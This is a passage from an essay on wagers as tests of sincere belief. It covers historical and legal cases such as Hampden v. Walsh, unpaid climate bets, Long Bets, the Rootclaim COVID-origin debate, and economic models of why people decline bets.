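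Hampden spent years accusing Wallace of fraud. The Law Gazette quotes his warning to Wallace's wife that her husband might come home with "every bone in his head smashed to pulp". A court fined him £100 for the threats, and a libel jary awarded Wallace £600, but Hampden then pleaded bankruptcy. In October 1872 The Standard's *The Late Wager Respecting the Rotundity of the World* reported his arrest for libelling Wallace again, on a postcard. In 1875 the Lord Chief Justice, Alexander Cockburn, sentenced him to a year in prison for another libel. Hampden was still in jail when Cockburn ruled that he could have his £500 back.

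### What the courts will enforce

Hampden had sued Walsh, not Wallace. In *Hampden v. Walsh*, which the Queen's Bench Division decided in January 1876, Walsh's lawyers argued that the agreement was a scientific experiment, not a wager. Cockburn disagreed because Hampden had wanted "to establish his own view in a marked and triumphant manner" and the agreement used the word "wager".

The Gaming Act 1845 made all wagers void and barred lawsuits to recover money won on a bet or deposited with a stakeholder. The judges followed earlier cases that had applied the bar on recovering deposits only to a winner suing for the loser's deposit. A literal reading might have defeated Hampden's claim too. They treated a stakeholder as mainly the agent of each depositor, who could revoke the stakeholder's authority to pay until the money was handed over, even after losing the bet. The deposit had kept Hampden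 from disappearing with his stake, but he could still demand it back. He would have had no claim if Walsh had paid Wallace before he objected. Because he objected first, Walsh owed him £500 and £200 in costs, which Wallace covered.

Parliament reversed the rule in the Gambling Act 2005. Since September 2007, when the relevant part took effect, courts in England have been able to enforce a contract even if it relates to gambling. A winner can now sue, but must still show that both people meant to make a binding agreement, which may be difficult if the bet began as a boast on social media.

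In the United States the law varies by state, and many states remain closer to the Victorian position. Williston explains in *The Law Of Contracts*, a treatise first published in 1920, that a winner cannot sue the stakeholder for the whole pot, and that a loser who objects in time can recover his deposit. If the stakeholder ignores the objection, the loser can sue either him or the winner. Asking the stakeholder to hold the money "until further notice" does not count as an objection. New York's General Obligations Law is harsher on winners, since it voids private bets on any "unknown or contingent event" and allows the loser to recover the stake even after the stakeholder has paid it out. For most private bets between Americans, then, the threat of a lawsuit gives the loser little reason to pay beyond his sense of honour.

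### Reading the result

Most bets on measurable facts avoid Carpenter's kind of obstruction because the bettors use a figure that somebody else publishes. That works only while the publisher keeps updating the figure. The Met Office stopped updating HadCRUT3 in 2014, so if Whitehouse and Annan had bet on that dataset for ten years instead of four, they would have run out of data. Bettors can name a replacement in case the dataset ends, as well as fixing the version and the reading date.

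The simplest fallback is to void the bet. After 847 people had made forecasts, Metaculus annulled *Will the Manifold market "Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?"* (2025), a question about where another site's odds would stand at the end of the year. Voiding is fair when neither side is ahead, but it may give a losing bettor a reason to find fault with the source.

When no single number can settle a bet, the bettors can rely on an institution's announcement. IBTimes UK's *Sceptic Michael Shermer Reportedly Bets That 'Extraterrestrials Will Not Be Confirmed'* (2026) describes a $1,000 bet by Shermer, a writer who has spent decades debunking paranormal claims. He wins unless NASA, the National Science Foundation and the American Astronomical Society confirm extraterrestrial intelligence by the end of 2030. The bet is therefore on what three cautious organisations will announce within about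 four years. That is easier to check than whether aliens exist, and it also makes Shermer less likely to lose.

Other claims need a person to judge them. Litt judged his own bet with Besiroglu and conceded it, but few people would trust an opponent to judge their bet.

### Who has paid

Climate bets are the best-known record of what happens when nobody holds the stakes. Gavin Schmidt listed several of them in February 2021, and E&E News reported on Hope's two opponents in 2016.

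| Loser | Bet | Payment when reported |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh Ellsaesser | $100 with James Hansen in 1989 that no temperature record would fall within three years | Paid in January 1991 |
| Alan Rudge | £1,000 with Hope | Paid |
| Ian Plimer | £1,000 with Hope | Hope could not reach him |
| Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev | $10,000 with Annan | Unpaid, and no reply to emails |
| Pierre Gosselin and his readers | Charity bet on the 2010s | Gosselin and some readers paid, many did not |
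| Joe Bastardi | Dinners with Hausfather | Four or five dinners outstanding |
| Joe Romm | Arctic sea ice, with Connolley, Annan and Brian Schmidt | Unpaid |

Slow payment is not limited to people who doubt global warming, as most of these losers did. Romm, a physicist and climate blogger, had bet on an early date for an essentially ice-free Arctic, and lost to three bettors with mainstream scientific views who thought it would take longer. The list may also be too harsh on Gosselin's readers, because Gavin Schmidt wrote only five weeks after the end of the decade they had bet on, and some of them may have paid later. The solar physicists did not have that excuse, since their bet had ended more than three years before he wrote.

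Elsewhere, losers have often paid without any deposit. According to Wired, the astronomer George Djorgovski won bets against two theorists, Frank Shu and David Spergel, who both conceded. Shu paid in wine worth as much as 100 gallons of petrol. In Econlib's *I win a bet that I had forgotten* (2024), a blogger describes hearing from a man who offered to pay a bet the blogger had forgotten. The blogger told him that a surprising number of other people had reneged, then noticed a clause that meant the man owed nothing. Winners tend to write about losers who refuse to pay or who are unusually honourable, so nobody can calculate a default rate from these stories.

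Without escrow, a bet is a weaker test of good faith, but it still has some power if the bettor cares about being known as a defaulter. Gavin Schmidt concluded that the power to tell good faith from bad "vanishes" if people bet without escrow and have no intention of paying, which is right only for someone who doesn't care at all about that reputation. A selfish loser pays when defaulting would hurt him more than paying the debt, so his real stake is the smaller of the debt and the harm from defaulting. The table shows how this affects an even bet for $10,000, assuming the opponent will pay.

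| What the bettor's good name is worth to him | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| $10,000 or more | 50% |
| $2,000 | 17% |
| $500 | 5% |
| Nothing | 0% |

Someone who values his reputation at $500 can bet on cooling while privately believing there is only a 1 in 15 chance of it, because he can refuse to pay if he loses. A small bet between colleagues is much better evidence of what they believe, because hardly anyone would sacrifice a professional reputation to avoid paying $100. Raising the stake without putting it in escrow can therefore make a bet less informative.

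Default risk also affects what a bet reveals about how confident the person who does intend to pay is. If Annan had thought there was only an even chance that the physicists would honour their $10,000 bet, he would have been risking $10,000 to win an average of $5,000, and would have needed a 67% chance of warming to break even. By accepting, he would then have shown more confidence than the even stakes suggest.

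The physicists may have sincerely expected cooling in 2005 and later found it too painful to part with $10,000, so their failure to pay doesn't prove they were bluffing. But an onlooker can't tell whether they ever meant to pay, and this is the part of Gavin Schmidt's complaint that still holds.

### Paying in advance

In *Long Term Bets*, the blogger jefftk lists three ways to secure payment. The easiest, and the one he uses most, is to bet with people he trusts and confirm the terms by email. When the bet is larger or there is less trust, the bettors can put their stakes in a joint investment account, although one of them might still take the money. When there is very little trust, he recommends Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's charity betting site.

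Bettors each pay at least $200 into Long Bets when they make a bet, so the winner never has to collect from the loser. The Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets* explains that the site invests the money, keeps half of the growth, and gives the rest of the fund to the winner's chosen charity. Ted Seides, a hedge fund investor, conceded his $1 million bet with Warren Buffett in May 2017. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* reports that he blamed the stock market's unexpectedly strong returns, but he could not have withheld the money.

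The security is expensive. jefftk (2019), in *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, asked how sure a bettor has to be before a bet sends more money to his favourite charity, on average, than investing the stake for that charity himself. Suppose each $1 grows to $G by the end of the bet. Two stakes of $1 would grow to $2G, but the site keeps half the growth, which leaves 1 + G for the winner's charity. The bettor breaks even if his chance of winning is

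G / (1 + G)

At a return of 7% a year, a bettor with equal stakes needs a 66% chance of winning a ten-year bet to do as well as investing the stake. The figure rises to 75% for 16 years and 90% for 32 years. The site was meant to encourage long-term thinking, but its fee takes the most from the longest bets.

This calculation gives no value to a donation to the opponent's charity. If the bettor thinks that charity is nearly as good as his own, he loses very little by being wrong, and if he had planned to give the money away anyway, he loses no spending money. Long Bets thus removes the temptation to default and most of the financial pain of losing. A bluffer might think the attention is worth giving $200 to a good cause. In the comments on *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, a programmer of the site replied that its users mainly want to make a public point, not to maximise their donations. The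 site seems best understood as a reliable public record of who predicted what, though its stakes are weak evidence of how strongly anyone believed it.

### Rees and Pinker

Paying in advance does not help if nobody can establish who won. In 2002 Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted on Long Bets that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side for $400 in 2017, arguing that few people want to cause senseless destruction and that fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug.

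COVID-19 then caused far more than a million casualties. The count, which the terms left to health agencies, was never in doubt. But the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the outcome depended on whether the virus had jumped from animals to people or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan.

Rees recalls in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), which he wrote with Pinker, that the two men conferred in the first week of January 2021. Most experts then favoured a natural origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but both men agreed at once to postpone the decision. By June they thought the bet might never be settled. The science writer Matt Ridley had expected Rees to pay, which he thought would be the wrong result.

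Experts and officials still disagree about COVID's origin. Fortune (2025) reported that the CIA had come to favour a laboratory origin, but with low confidence. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), more than 50 superforecasters put the chance of a natural origin at 74%. Turley (2026), in *This is Going to Surprise Some People*, quotes Ashish Jha, who coordinated the White House's COVID response under Joe Biden, as saying he once thought the origin was "almost surely" natural but now thinks a lab leak more likely. Venter, Manuguerra and colleagues (2026), members of the World Health Organization's advisory group, titled their Nature summary of the group's investigation *COVID's origins: what we do and don't know*.

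Rees and Pinker could have avoided the stalemate by agreeing in advance on a standard of proof and on who wins if nobody meets it. For example, "Pinker wins unless the WHO concludes that a laboratory was responsible" would have settled the bet. They could also have split the money by probability, which would have given Pinker's charity 74% based on the superforecasters' figures. Long Bets does not allow that because it requires a single winner to "force lucidity" in the terms, although the rule did not clarify the cause in this case.

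Another pair of bettors did use a poll. In 2024 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet that new evidence over two years would not lead superforecasters to favour a lab leak. He kept the terms secret to avoid influencing the poll. In August 2026 he announced in the blog's *Open Thread 446* that he had won $250,000 from a counterparty who wished to remain anonymous. He admitted that he had been betting at least as much that decisive evidence rarely turns up four to six years after an event, and that people rarely change their minds without it. So someone who thought a lab leak was 60% likely could sensibly have taken his side.

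### A debate before judges

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur who had sold a company to PayPal for $169 million, preferred to let judges decide such questions. His project Rootclaim analyses them by assigning a likelihood ratio to each piece of evidence and multiplying the ratios. He offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions. If the answer would eventually become known, the bettors would wait for it. Otherwise they would debate before judges they both accepted. Rootclaim had concluded that COVID-19 probably came from a laboratory. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student, accepted the challenge, although $100,000 was a large part of his savings.

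Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* reports that Wilf and Miller found two judges through a public appeal: Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician who had worked on viruses. Each judge earned $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The debate had three sessions, on the early cases, the virus's genes and how to weigh the evidence. In each, both sides argued their case and then spent three hours answering questions from the judges and each other. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, replaced Wilf for the session on genetics.

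Miller thought any fair judge had an 80% chance of favouring him, and that he would lose his money only if both judges went against him. If their votes were independent, the chance of that was 0.2², or 4%. But the judges were watching the same debate, so a bad performance might easily have lost him both votes. If they always agreed, his risk of losing $100,000 would have been 20%. Assuming a split vote returned the stakes, his expected gain was $60,000 either way (64% minus 4%, or 80% minus 20%, of the stake), so if he made a mistake, it affected only his estimate of the risk.

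Miller emphasised that the earliest known cases clustered at a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals. About one resident in 10,000 worked there, so he put the chance that a leaked virus would first appear there at 1 in 10,000. Wilf replied that a crowded indoor market was a likely place for an outbreak already under way to be noticed. He also pointed to the city's large coronavirus laboratory and to the virus's furin cleavage site, which helps it infect human airways and which its known close relatives lack. Both judges decided for Miller and explained why in written decisions of 10,000 and 30,000 words.

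Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, objected that the judges had in effect averaged two incompatible sets of numbers, because he had moderated his own figures to allow for errors in his reasoning and Miller had not. For example, Wilf said he could have put the chance of the cleavage site evolving naturally at 1 in a million, but had used 1 in 20. Multiplying Miller's market figure by Wilf's moderated one gives odds of 500 to 1 for a natural origin. Using Wilf's unmoderated figure instead gives odds of 100 to 1 for a lab leak.

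The arithmetic is a good reason to distrust the method but a weaker one to distrust the verdict, because both judges said their calculations only supplemented ordinary reasoning. Stansifer doubted whether such a calculation was appropriate at all. Alexander compared six people's calculations and found that their answers spanned 23 orders of magnitude. Some of that range came from one slide on which Miller multiplied about twenty improbabilities together. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* later clarified that he did this only to mock Rootclaim.

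A more serious problem is that judges may reward the better debater. Miller seemed to remember every study and had slides ready for every challenge, and Wilf conceded in his closing argument that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone. Suppose that a panel that follows the evidence picks the true side 80% of the time. A verdict for Miller is then four times as likely if the virus had a natural origin as if it came from a laboratory. If Miller was the better debater, and there is a 50% chance that the panel picks the better debater regardless of the evidence, the ratio falls to 1.5 (0.9 / 0.6). Good Judgment's superforecasters reached a similar conclusion to the judges, but they listed the debate among the ten sources they found most interesting, so their agreement is not fully independent support.

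Wilf has proposed written debates and more frequent feedback from the judges, which would reduce the advantage of a quick memory. Alexander likes both ideas but doubts they would have changed this result. Neither change would remove the first obstacle, agreeing on the judges. When Alexander wrote his review, a similar bet between Wilf and Steve Kirsch, a wealthy opponent of COVID vaccines, had been stuck at that stage for a year. Losing did not persuade Wilf either. By the end of the debate, Rootclaim had revised its analysis and put the probability of a lab leak higher than before.

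## Why a sincere believer may turn a bet down

Most offers to bet don't lead to a bet. Caplan estimated on Econlib in 2010 that even a small sum deters more than 95% of the people who disagree with him. In *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, published on Bet On It, he concludes that a normal person who won't back a claim with money is "shifty as a weasel". Scott Sumner, who does not bet, disagrees. "Don't assume that non-bettors are cowards, or phonies," he wrote on Econlib in December 2024.

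One way to test whether someone turned down a bet for a sincere reason is to change the terms so that the reason no longer applies. If it was sincere, they should then accept. The change must not make the bet more attractive to someone who privately disbelieves the claim. Better odds are therefore a poor test, because even a disbeliever will accept if the odds are good enough.

### What the other person may know

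A reader of Econlib (2021) recalled making three or four bets with a brother as a young teenager, often about facts such as who wrote a book. The reader was 100% sure each time, lost every bet, and learned for less than $10 that the brother was probably right whenever he was willing to bet. This is an example of adverse selection, in which the people who accept an offer tend to know something that the person making it does not.

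Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, worked out how cautious people should be about betting when the other person may have private evidence. In his example, two people consider a bet on whether a Republican will win the 2008 presidential election. They start with different probabilities, called priors, and each knows the other's. Each then receives private evidence, which Morris represents as a number s between 0 and 1. High numbers are more common if the Republican is going to win, and low numbers if not. The likelihood ratio in favour of a Republican win is s / (1 − s), so 0.5 is neutral and 0.8 favours the Republican by 4 to 1. An outsider names a price, both people decide at the same time, and the bet goes ahead only if both accept.

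Suppose the person backing the Republican starts out 75% confident that the Republican will win, the opponent starts at 25%, and the price is 50 cents. A backer who considered only her own evidence would accept on any signal above 0.25. But the bet happens only if the opponent also accepts, which he does only when his own signal is low. She therefore has to treat his acceptance as evidence against the Republican, and he has to treat hers as evidence for the Republican. When each responds as well as possible to the other, she accepts only above 0.5 and he accepts only below 0.5. An opponent who follows that rule is three times as likely to accept if the Republican is going to lose, so his acceptance lowers the estimate of a backer with a neutral signal from 75% to 50%. The two would bet 53% of the time if both ignored what the other might know, but they bet only 19% of the time when they take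 it into account.

If their priors are closer together, they may never bet. A prior of 75% is the same as odds of 3 to 1, and in this example no bet occurs at any price unless one person's prior odds are more than four times the other's. The four comes from multiplying two by two. If the backer accepts signals above b and the opponent accepts signals below a, their prior odds must differ by a factor of

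(1 + 1/b) × (1 + 1/(1 − a))

and each bracket is greater than 2. An acceptance could come from any signal beyond the cutoff, so as evidence it is more than twice as strong as the weakest signal on which that person would accept. Each side has to allow for this in the other.

| One person's prior | The other's prior | Ratio of prior odds | Will they ever bet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 2.25 | No |
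| 79% | 50% | 3.8 | No |
| 67% | 33% | 4 | No, exactly on the border |
| 80% | 30% | 9.3 | Yes, on some signals |

The second row shows the probabilities of Silver and Scarborough, who by this standard should not have bet at any odds. But the factor of four depends on how strong the private evidence is. With weaker evidence a smaller gap is enough, and neither man is likely to have had private evidence as strong as the signals in Morris's example.

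Even people whose beliefs are far enough apart to bet have less room to agree on a price. If the believer says 80% and the doubter says 30%, any price between 30 and 80 cents would ordinarily suit both. By Morris's formulas, if both have seen neutral signals, the believer will pay at most 59 cents and the doubter will accept no less than 55. So someone who says 80% but refuses to pay 65 cents may be sincere.

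Morris also shows that better odds can lead a sincere person to refuse a bet. In his second example, one person starts out giving an event a probability of 5/6 and the other gives it 1/2, and each sees a good or bad signal that is right two-thirds of the time. After a bad signal, the first person's probability falls to 71%. He will pay 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the event happens, because his opponent would take the other side whatever she had seen. At 60 cents he refuses, because she would now accept only after a bad signal of her own, which would bring his probability down to 56%. At 50 cents he accepts again.

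Morris quotes another economist, Bewley, who found such suspicion hard to reconcile with the fact that people "usually seem very fond of their own decisions". A second reader of Econlib pointed out that hidden knowledge matters when two people without internet access argue about the capital of Turkey, but less in a public debate where both sides can check the facts. Temperature records are public, so a climate bettor has little reason to fear that an opponent has secret data, but he may still fear that the opponent understands the data better. In a textbook example that Morris borrows, you tell a room full of meteorologists that the chance of rain is 95%, and they all rush to bet against you. You would probably reconsider your forecast even if they had shown you all their charts.

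A proposer can reduce this fear by first setting out the evidence, then finding a third person to bet against the believer at the same odds, someone who clearly knows no more than the believer does. Neither step makes the bet more attractive to a bluffer, who still expects to lose.

### Why people with the same prior should never bet

In Morris's model, people bet only because their priors differ. Many economic models instead assume a common prior, which means that everyone would have assigned the same probabilities before receiving any private evidence. In those models, people disagree only because they have seen different evidence, and an offer to bet reveals something about the evidence behind it.

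Suppose two players each draw a number from 1 to 5 and can bet $10 on who has the higher one if both agree, with no payment for a tie. A player with a 4 should refuse, even though a 4 beats three of the other player's five possible numbers and loses to only one. A player with a 1 can't win and will refuse. A 2 can beat only a 1, so a player with a 2 should refuse as well. The same reasoning then applies to a 3 and a 4, which leaves only players with a 5, who can only tie.

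Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982) proved in *Don't Bet on It* that if two people share a prior, and it is common knowledge what sorts of evidence each might have, then simply discussing whether a proposed bet is acceptable reveals enough of their private information to make it unacceptable. Common knowledge means that both people know something, both know that the other knows it, and so on.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved the better-known no-trade theorem in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*. If risk-averse traders have already made every exchange that benefits both sides and then receive private information, they can never agree on a further trade. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* gives a short argument for the simplest case, in which the traders share a prior. If a further trade left everyone at least as well off, the original allocation could not have been the best available.

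People do bet, so at least one of the assumptions must often fail. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) disputes that every trader can calculate the equilibrium price. For disputed claims, the assumption of a common prior is the more obvious weakness. Annan and the Russian solar physicists had different theories of what drives the climate, and there is no obvious reason they should have started from the same probability.

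Morris, in *Trade and Information*, distinguishes a common prior from what he calls concordant beliefs. People with concordant beliefs agree on what each piece of evidence would mean but may start from different probabilities. They can sensibly bet with each other before any private evidence arrives. The theorem applies only after they have made all the bets they both want, when new evidence gives them no reason to bet again. Two people who have argued for years without betting have not reached that point, so the theorem gives them no reason to decline a first bet.

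### Bet or update

Someone who refuses a bet because the offer conveys information should also revise their belief to reflect that information. This is the reasoning behind the betting rule on LessWrong, which some members call "bet or update". Suppose a friend flips a fair coin, looks at it, and offers to risk $90 to win $10 that it came up heads. If you still thought heads was 50% likely, you would expect to gain $40 by accepting. You can sincerely refuse only if the offer has convinced you that heads is at least 90% likely.

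If a person claims 75% but turns down a price of 55 cents, saying that the proposer may be better informed, she should sound less confident afterwards. If she still claims 75% the next morning, an onlooker can infer that either fear of the proposer's knowledge was not her reason or she has not adjusted her estimate to reflect it.

To lower a believer's confidence from 75% to 50%, an offer to bet has to be three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. To lower it from 99% to 50%, the offer has to be 99 times as likely. An offer from the brother who always turned out to be right might be that informative, but an offer from a stranger on the internet is not. Adverse selection can therefore explain why a fairly confident person declines moderate odds, but it rarely explains why someone who claims to be certain declines an even bet.

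Someone offered a bet may revise his opinion of the bet instead of the claim. If he suspects a trick in the resolution criterion, he can remain 99% sure that the world is warming and still doubt that he would win under this wording. The remedy is to let him write the criterion.

### Feeling out of one's depth

People also avoid some bets in which nobody could be exploiting them. Daniel Ellsberg described the classic case in 1961. One box contains 50 red and 50 green balls, and another contains 100 balls, red and green in unknown proportions. You choose a colour and a box, draw a ball, and win $20 if it is your colour. Most people prefer the first box, whichever colour they choose. They can't be acting on probabilities alone, because red and green can't both be less than 50% likely in the second box.

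Morris thinks people who avoid bets with unknown probabilities are misapplying a sensible habit. Outside the laboratory, someone who asks for odds at which you would bet either way is "probably about to exploit you", so it makes sense to be wary. People stay wary in the laboratory, even when they can choose which colour to bet on.

Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, propose a different explanation, which is that people like to bet on subjects they feel they understand and dislike betting on subjects they don't, even when they think the chance of winning is the same. In their first experiment, 55 students answered 30 multiple-choice questions and stated how confident they were in each answer. They then chose between betting on their answer and playing a lottery whose chance of winning equalled their stated confidence. When their confidence was 50% or less, students playing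 for money bet on their answer 29% of the time, and the others did so 22% of the time. When it was 75% or more, the two groups bet on their answer 55% and 69% of the time.

Confidence and knowledge usually go together. To separate them, another experiment had 108 students predict things such as which film would win the Oscar for best picture, where even a well-informed guess is often more likely to be wrong than right. The students then chose between betting on their prediction and betting on a lottery that matched the chance they gave it. When that chance was below 50%, they preferred their prediction 61% of the time on subjects they felt they knew well, and 36% of the time on others.

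The preference costs bettors money. Heath and Tversky studied 23 students who considered themselves knowledgeable about either politics or football but not both. The students predicted 20 election results and 20 football games, then ranked sets of three bets that, by their own estimates, were equally likely to win: one on their strong subject, one on their weak subject and one on a lottery.

| Bet | Times ranked first | How often it would have won |
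|---|---|---|
| Strong subject | 192 | 60% |
| Lottery | 74 | 69% |
| Weak subject | 79 | 64% |

The students most often chose the bet that was least likely to win, because they were more overconfident about the subject they knew. Heath and Tversky estimated that this cost them 15% of their expected earnings, though the rounded percentages in the table give 13%.

In the last experiment, which did not use stated probabilities, the researchers asked 68 Stanford students for the lowest sum they would take in place of bets that paid $15 if a statement was true. Some statements concerned familiar things, such as the distance from San Francisco to New York, and others concerned unfamiliar things, such as the distance from Beijing to Bangkok. Different students valued each statement and its opposite. Since one of the two had to pay out, the average value should have been $7.50. It was $7.12 for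 familiar subjects and $5.96 for unfamiliar ones. The median values for the two sides of a question about student housing at Stanford added up to $17.50, compared with $10 for a similar question about the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. As de Finetti's argument implies, anyone who could trade at those values would be certain to profit.

Heath and Tversky explain the pattern by credit and blame. An expert can credit a win to her knowledge and call a loss an upset. Someone who knows little looks lucky if he wins and foolish if he loses. They cite earlier research in which people avoided the unknown box even more when they expected others to see its contents afterwards. That matters for a public bet, although the students in these experiments could win prizes but not lose their own money.

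The effect could explain why someone who sincerely repeats what climate scientists say won't bet on it, but it is too small to explain every such refusal. The students valued unfamiliar bets at about 80% of what they were worth on average. Someone with the same discount who thought a claim was 75% likely would pay up to 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the claim is true. That person should still accept even odds, which price the bet at 50 cents.

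Two choices based on the first experiment can distinguish this person from a bluffer. Suppose he says a claim is 75% likely. He first chooses between a prize if the claim is true and a lottery with a 75% chance of the same prize. He then chooses between the prize if the claim is false and a lottery with a 25% chance of it. Someone who merely feels out of his depth prefers the lottery both times. A bluffer who privately thinks the claim is 50% likely takes the first lottery but bets against the claim in the second choice, because that gives him a 50% chance of the prize instead of 25%.

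### Money already riding on the answer

A bet may also duplicate a risk that a person already bears. Suppose the owner of a solar company thinks the government is 60% likely to renew a subsidy. She will be worth $150,000 if it does and $50,000 if it doesn't. On the logarithmic scale behind the Kelly rule, a dollar matters three times as much to her without the subsidy as with it. If she bets a dollar on renewal at even odds, the 40% chance of losing it counts for twice as much as the 60% chance of winning one. She should refuse unless she can win more than $2 for every $1 she risks.

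By the same arithmetic, she would do best to bet $30,000 at even odds against renewal, even though she expects it to happen. Asking someone who refuses one side of a bet whether she would take the other is usually a good way to identify a bluffer, but in this case it would make a sincere person look like one.

The economist Noah Smith argued in his 2013 blog post *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* that a bet need not show what the bettor believes. He had made two bets, with pizza dinners as the stakes, that together could not leave him worse off. His fellow economist Brad DeLong gave him 50:1 odds against US inflation exceeding 5% by July 2015. Smith then took the opposite side with Patrick Chovanec, to whom he gave 25:1. If inflation passed 5%, Smith would win 50 dinners and lose 25. Otherwise he would win one and lose one. Someone who knew only about DeLong's bet would have wrongly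 concluded that Smith must put the chance of high inflation above 2%. Commenters in a LessWrong thread on the post were reminded of Stephen Hawking, who bet against the existence of black holes so that he would have some consolation if his life's work proved mistaken.

Tyler Cowen agreed with Smith, writing on Twitter that "portfolios reveal beliefs, bets reveal personality traits and public posturing." He had already challenged people who criticise non-bettors to publish their investments, which he called their "real bets". Caplan responded by describing his own on Econlib. Cowen's idea of a portfolio includes more than investments, and he wrote on Marginal Revolution that to learn what a person really thinks, you should look at whom they married, what they spend and how they use their time.

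Caplan replied that it is much harder to infer people's beliefs from their portfolios than from their bets. In Econlib (2009) he wrote that an index fund is a single bet on economic policy, the resilience of the economy and much else. He later added that most people rarely change their investments, however often they change their minds, and that they think about their savings and their opinions separately. Someone who bets on inflation, he argued, is almost certainly thinking about inflation, even if an ideal investor would be thinking about his mortgage too. Cowen answered that if people don't bother to fine-tune their portfolios, they won't bother to fine-tune a $100 bet either, and may make it for the same reasons that they cheer for a sports team.

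A sharper version of Cowen's challenge, which Caplan calls the "nuclear option," is that anyone with such foresight should be running a successful hedge fund. Caplan answered in 2021 that the market may already agree with him. Suppose he predicts that unemployment will fall to 4% within a year, and share prices already reflect such a fall. He can't profit by buying shares, but he can profit by betting against someone who thinks he is wrong. One reader objected that merely agreeing with the market takes no special insight. That is a fair criticism of boasting about the winnings, but it doesn't make the prediction insincere. Caplan's answer explains why someone who believes a forecast may have no investment to prove it. It doesn't defend someone who refuses a private bet at odds worse than the market's, because the market offers that person a better bet.

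In *Some points on betting*, the economist Eli Dourado argues that people are already too exposed to their own success or failure, and that betting on their opinions adds to the risk. He still thinks the expected winnings should often outweigh this added risk, so an onlooker can learn something from a refusal.

Existing exposure is a good excuse only where the claim plainly affects the person's income or career, and few people's finances depend on whether one six-year average temperature exceeds another. Where the person is exposed, the bettors can reduce the stake to a dinner, although a small stake also makes bluffing less risky. A better remedy is to bet on a closely related outcome that won't affect the person's income or career. For example, the owner of the solar company could bet on whether a country where she does no business will renew a similar subsidy.

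### Trouble and embarrassment

Somebody has to write a bet's terms, remember them and collect the money. Suppose this takes two hours and the bettor values their time at $50 an hour. At even odds, someone who is 80% sure expects to gain 60 cents for each dollar staked, so a stake of less than $167 isn't worth the effort. Someone who is 60% sure would have to stake $500 to cover the same time. But risk aversion discourages larger stakes, and Caplan notes that spouses may also object, since many think betting is irresponsible. One of his readers doubted that marriage explains much, because single and divorced professors did not seem to bet more often.

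Sumner's essay describes both problems. Before the 2024 presidential election, he gave Donald Trump a 75% chance of winning and a 50% chance of winning the popular vote. He recalls that betting markets put these chances at 60–65% and 25–30%. By his estimates, and at the middle of each market range, a $100 bet on Trump winning the presidency had an expected gain of $20, and a $100 bet on him winning the popular vote had an expected gain of about $82. He decided that a small bet wasn't worth the trouble of learning how the markets worked and opening an account. With $10,000 bets, the expected gains would have been $2,000 and about $8,200, so the trouble would have been a weaker reason to decline. He gives other reasons for not betting that much: the money is also his wife's, he has become more risk-averse with age, and even a large win would not change his life.

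He also dislikes private bets. He feels bad about taking $50 from a friend, and with a stranger, he knows he would pay if he lost but can't be sure of being paid if he won. Escrow would solve that problem, but he also worries that accepting one bet would lead the trolls who read his blog to demand more. A well-known person has to consider the burden of accepting challenges as a rule. Dourado makes the same point about Cowen, who had more than 20 times as many Twitter followers as Dourado and presumably far more challengers.

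A proposer can take on most of this work. He can draft the terms, pay both fees, put his stake in escrow, and promise not to treat one bet as a precedent. Another reader of Sumner's essay recommended trivial bets between friends, which avoid the problems of payment and of betting with strangers but still force both people to say exactly what they mean.

Losing in public may hurt more than losing the money. The economist Robert Murphy lost a bet on inflation to David R. Henderson in 2012. *Two Views (?) On Using Bets to Test Economic Theories* (2013), on Murphy's blog Consulting by RPM, reports that DeLong then said Murphy needed to study at the feet of Paul Krugman. Econlib's *Hail Bob Murphy* (2012) reports other observers "cackling with glee". Caplan called this deplorable and repeated his "Bettor's Oath", in which he promises not to shame anyone he beats, because a losing bettor deserves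 more honour than people who only talk.

Suppose two people bet $100 each at even odds, and one of them would pay $400 to avoid the embarrassment of losing but would gain no prestige by winning. He is risking $500 to gain $100, so his break-even probability is 83%, and he should refuse if he is only 75% sure. If the stakes rise to $1,000 each and the embarrassment stays the same, his break-even probability falls to 58%, so he may accept the larger bet after refusing the smaller one. If he can bet anonymously, as Scott Alexander's opponent did on the lab leak, it falls to 50%.

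The oath protects losers only from the people who swear it. Another economics blogger, Daniel Kuehn, noticed a further drawback at the time. He had thought that people bet on predictions to test theories and weed out nonsense, so a loss ought to count against the loser's theory. Criticising a theory is different from humiliating its holder, but onlookers sometimes confuse the two. A reader of Econlib (2016) complained that Caplan risks little reputation under his own rules, because he looks clever if he wins and brave if he loses.

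Some people think betting looks bad whatever the result. In *Why Do Bets Look Bad?* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson asks why an offer to bet doesn't simply impress people as a sign of confidence. He reasons that it must also have effects that count against it, or bets would not be so rare. The economist Barkley Rosser suggested one in a comment on Caplan's 2009 post, describing some bets as "macho posturing" that people use to shut down serious debate. Someone who sees betting that way may refuse a challenge because of how the proposer made it, and a polite offer in private would remove that reason.

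### Objections to betting itself

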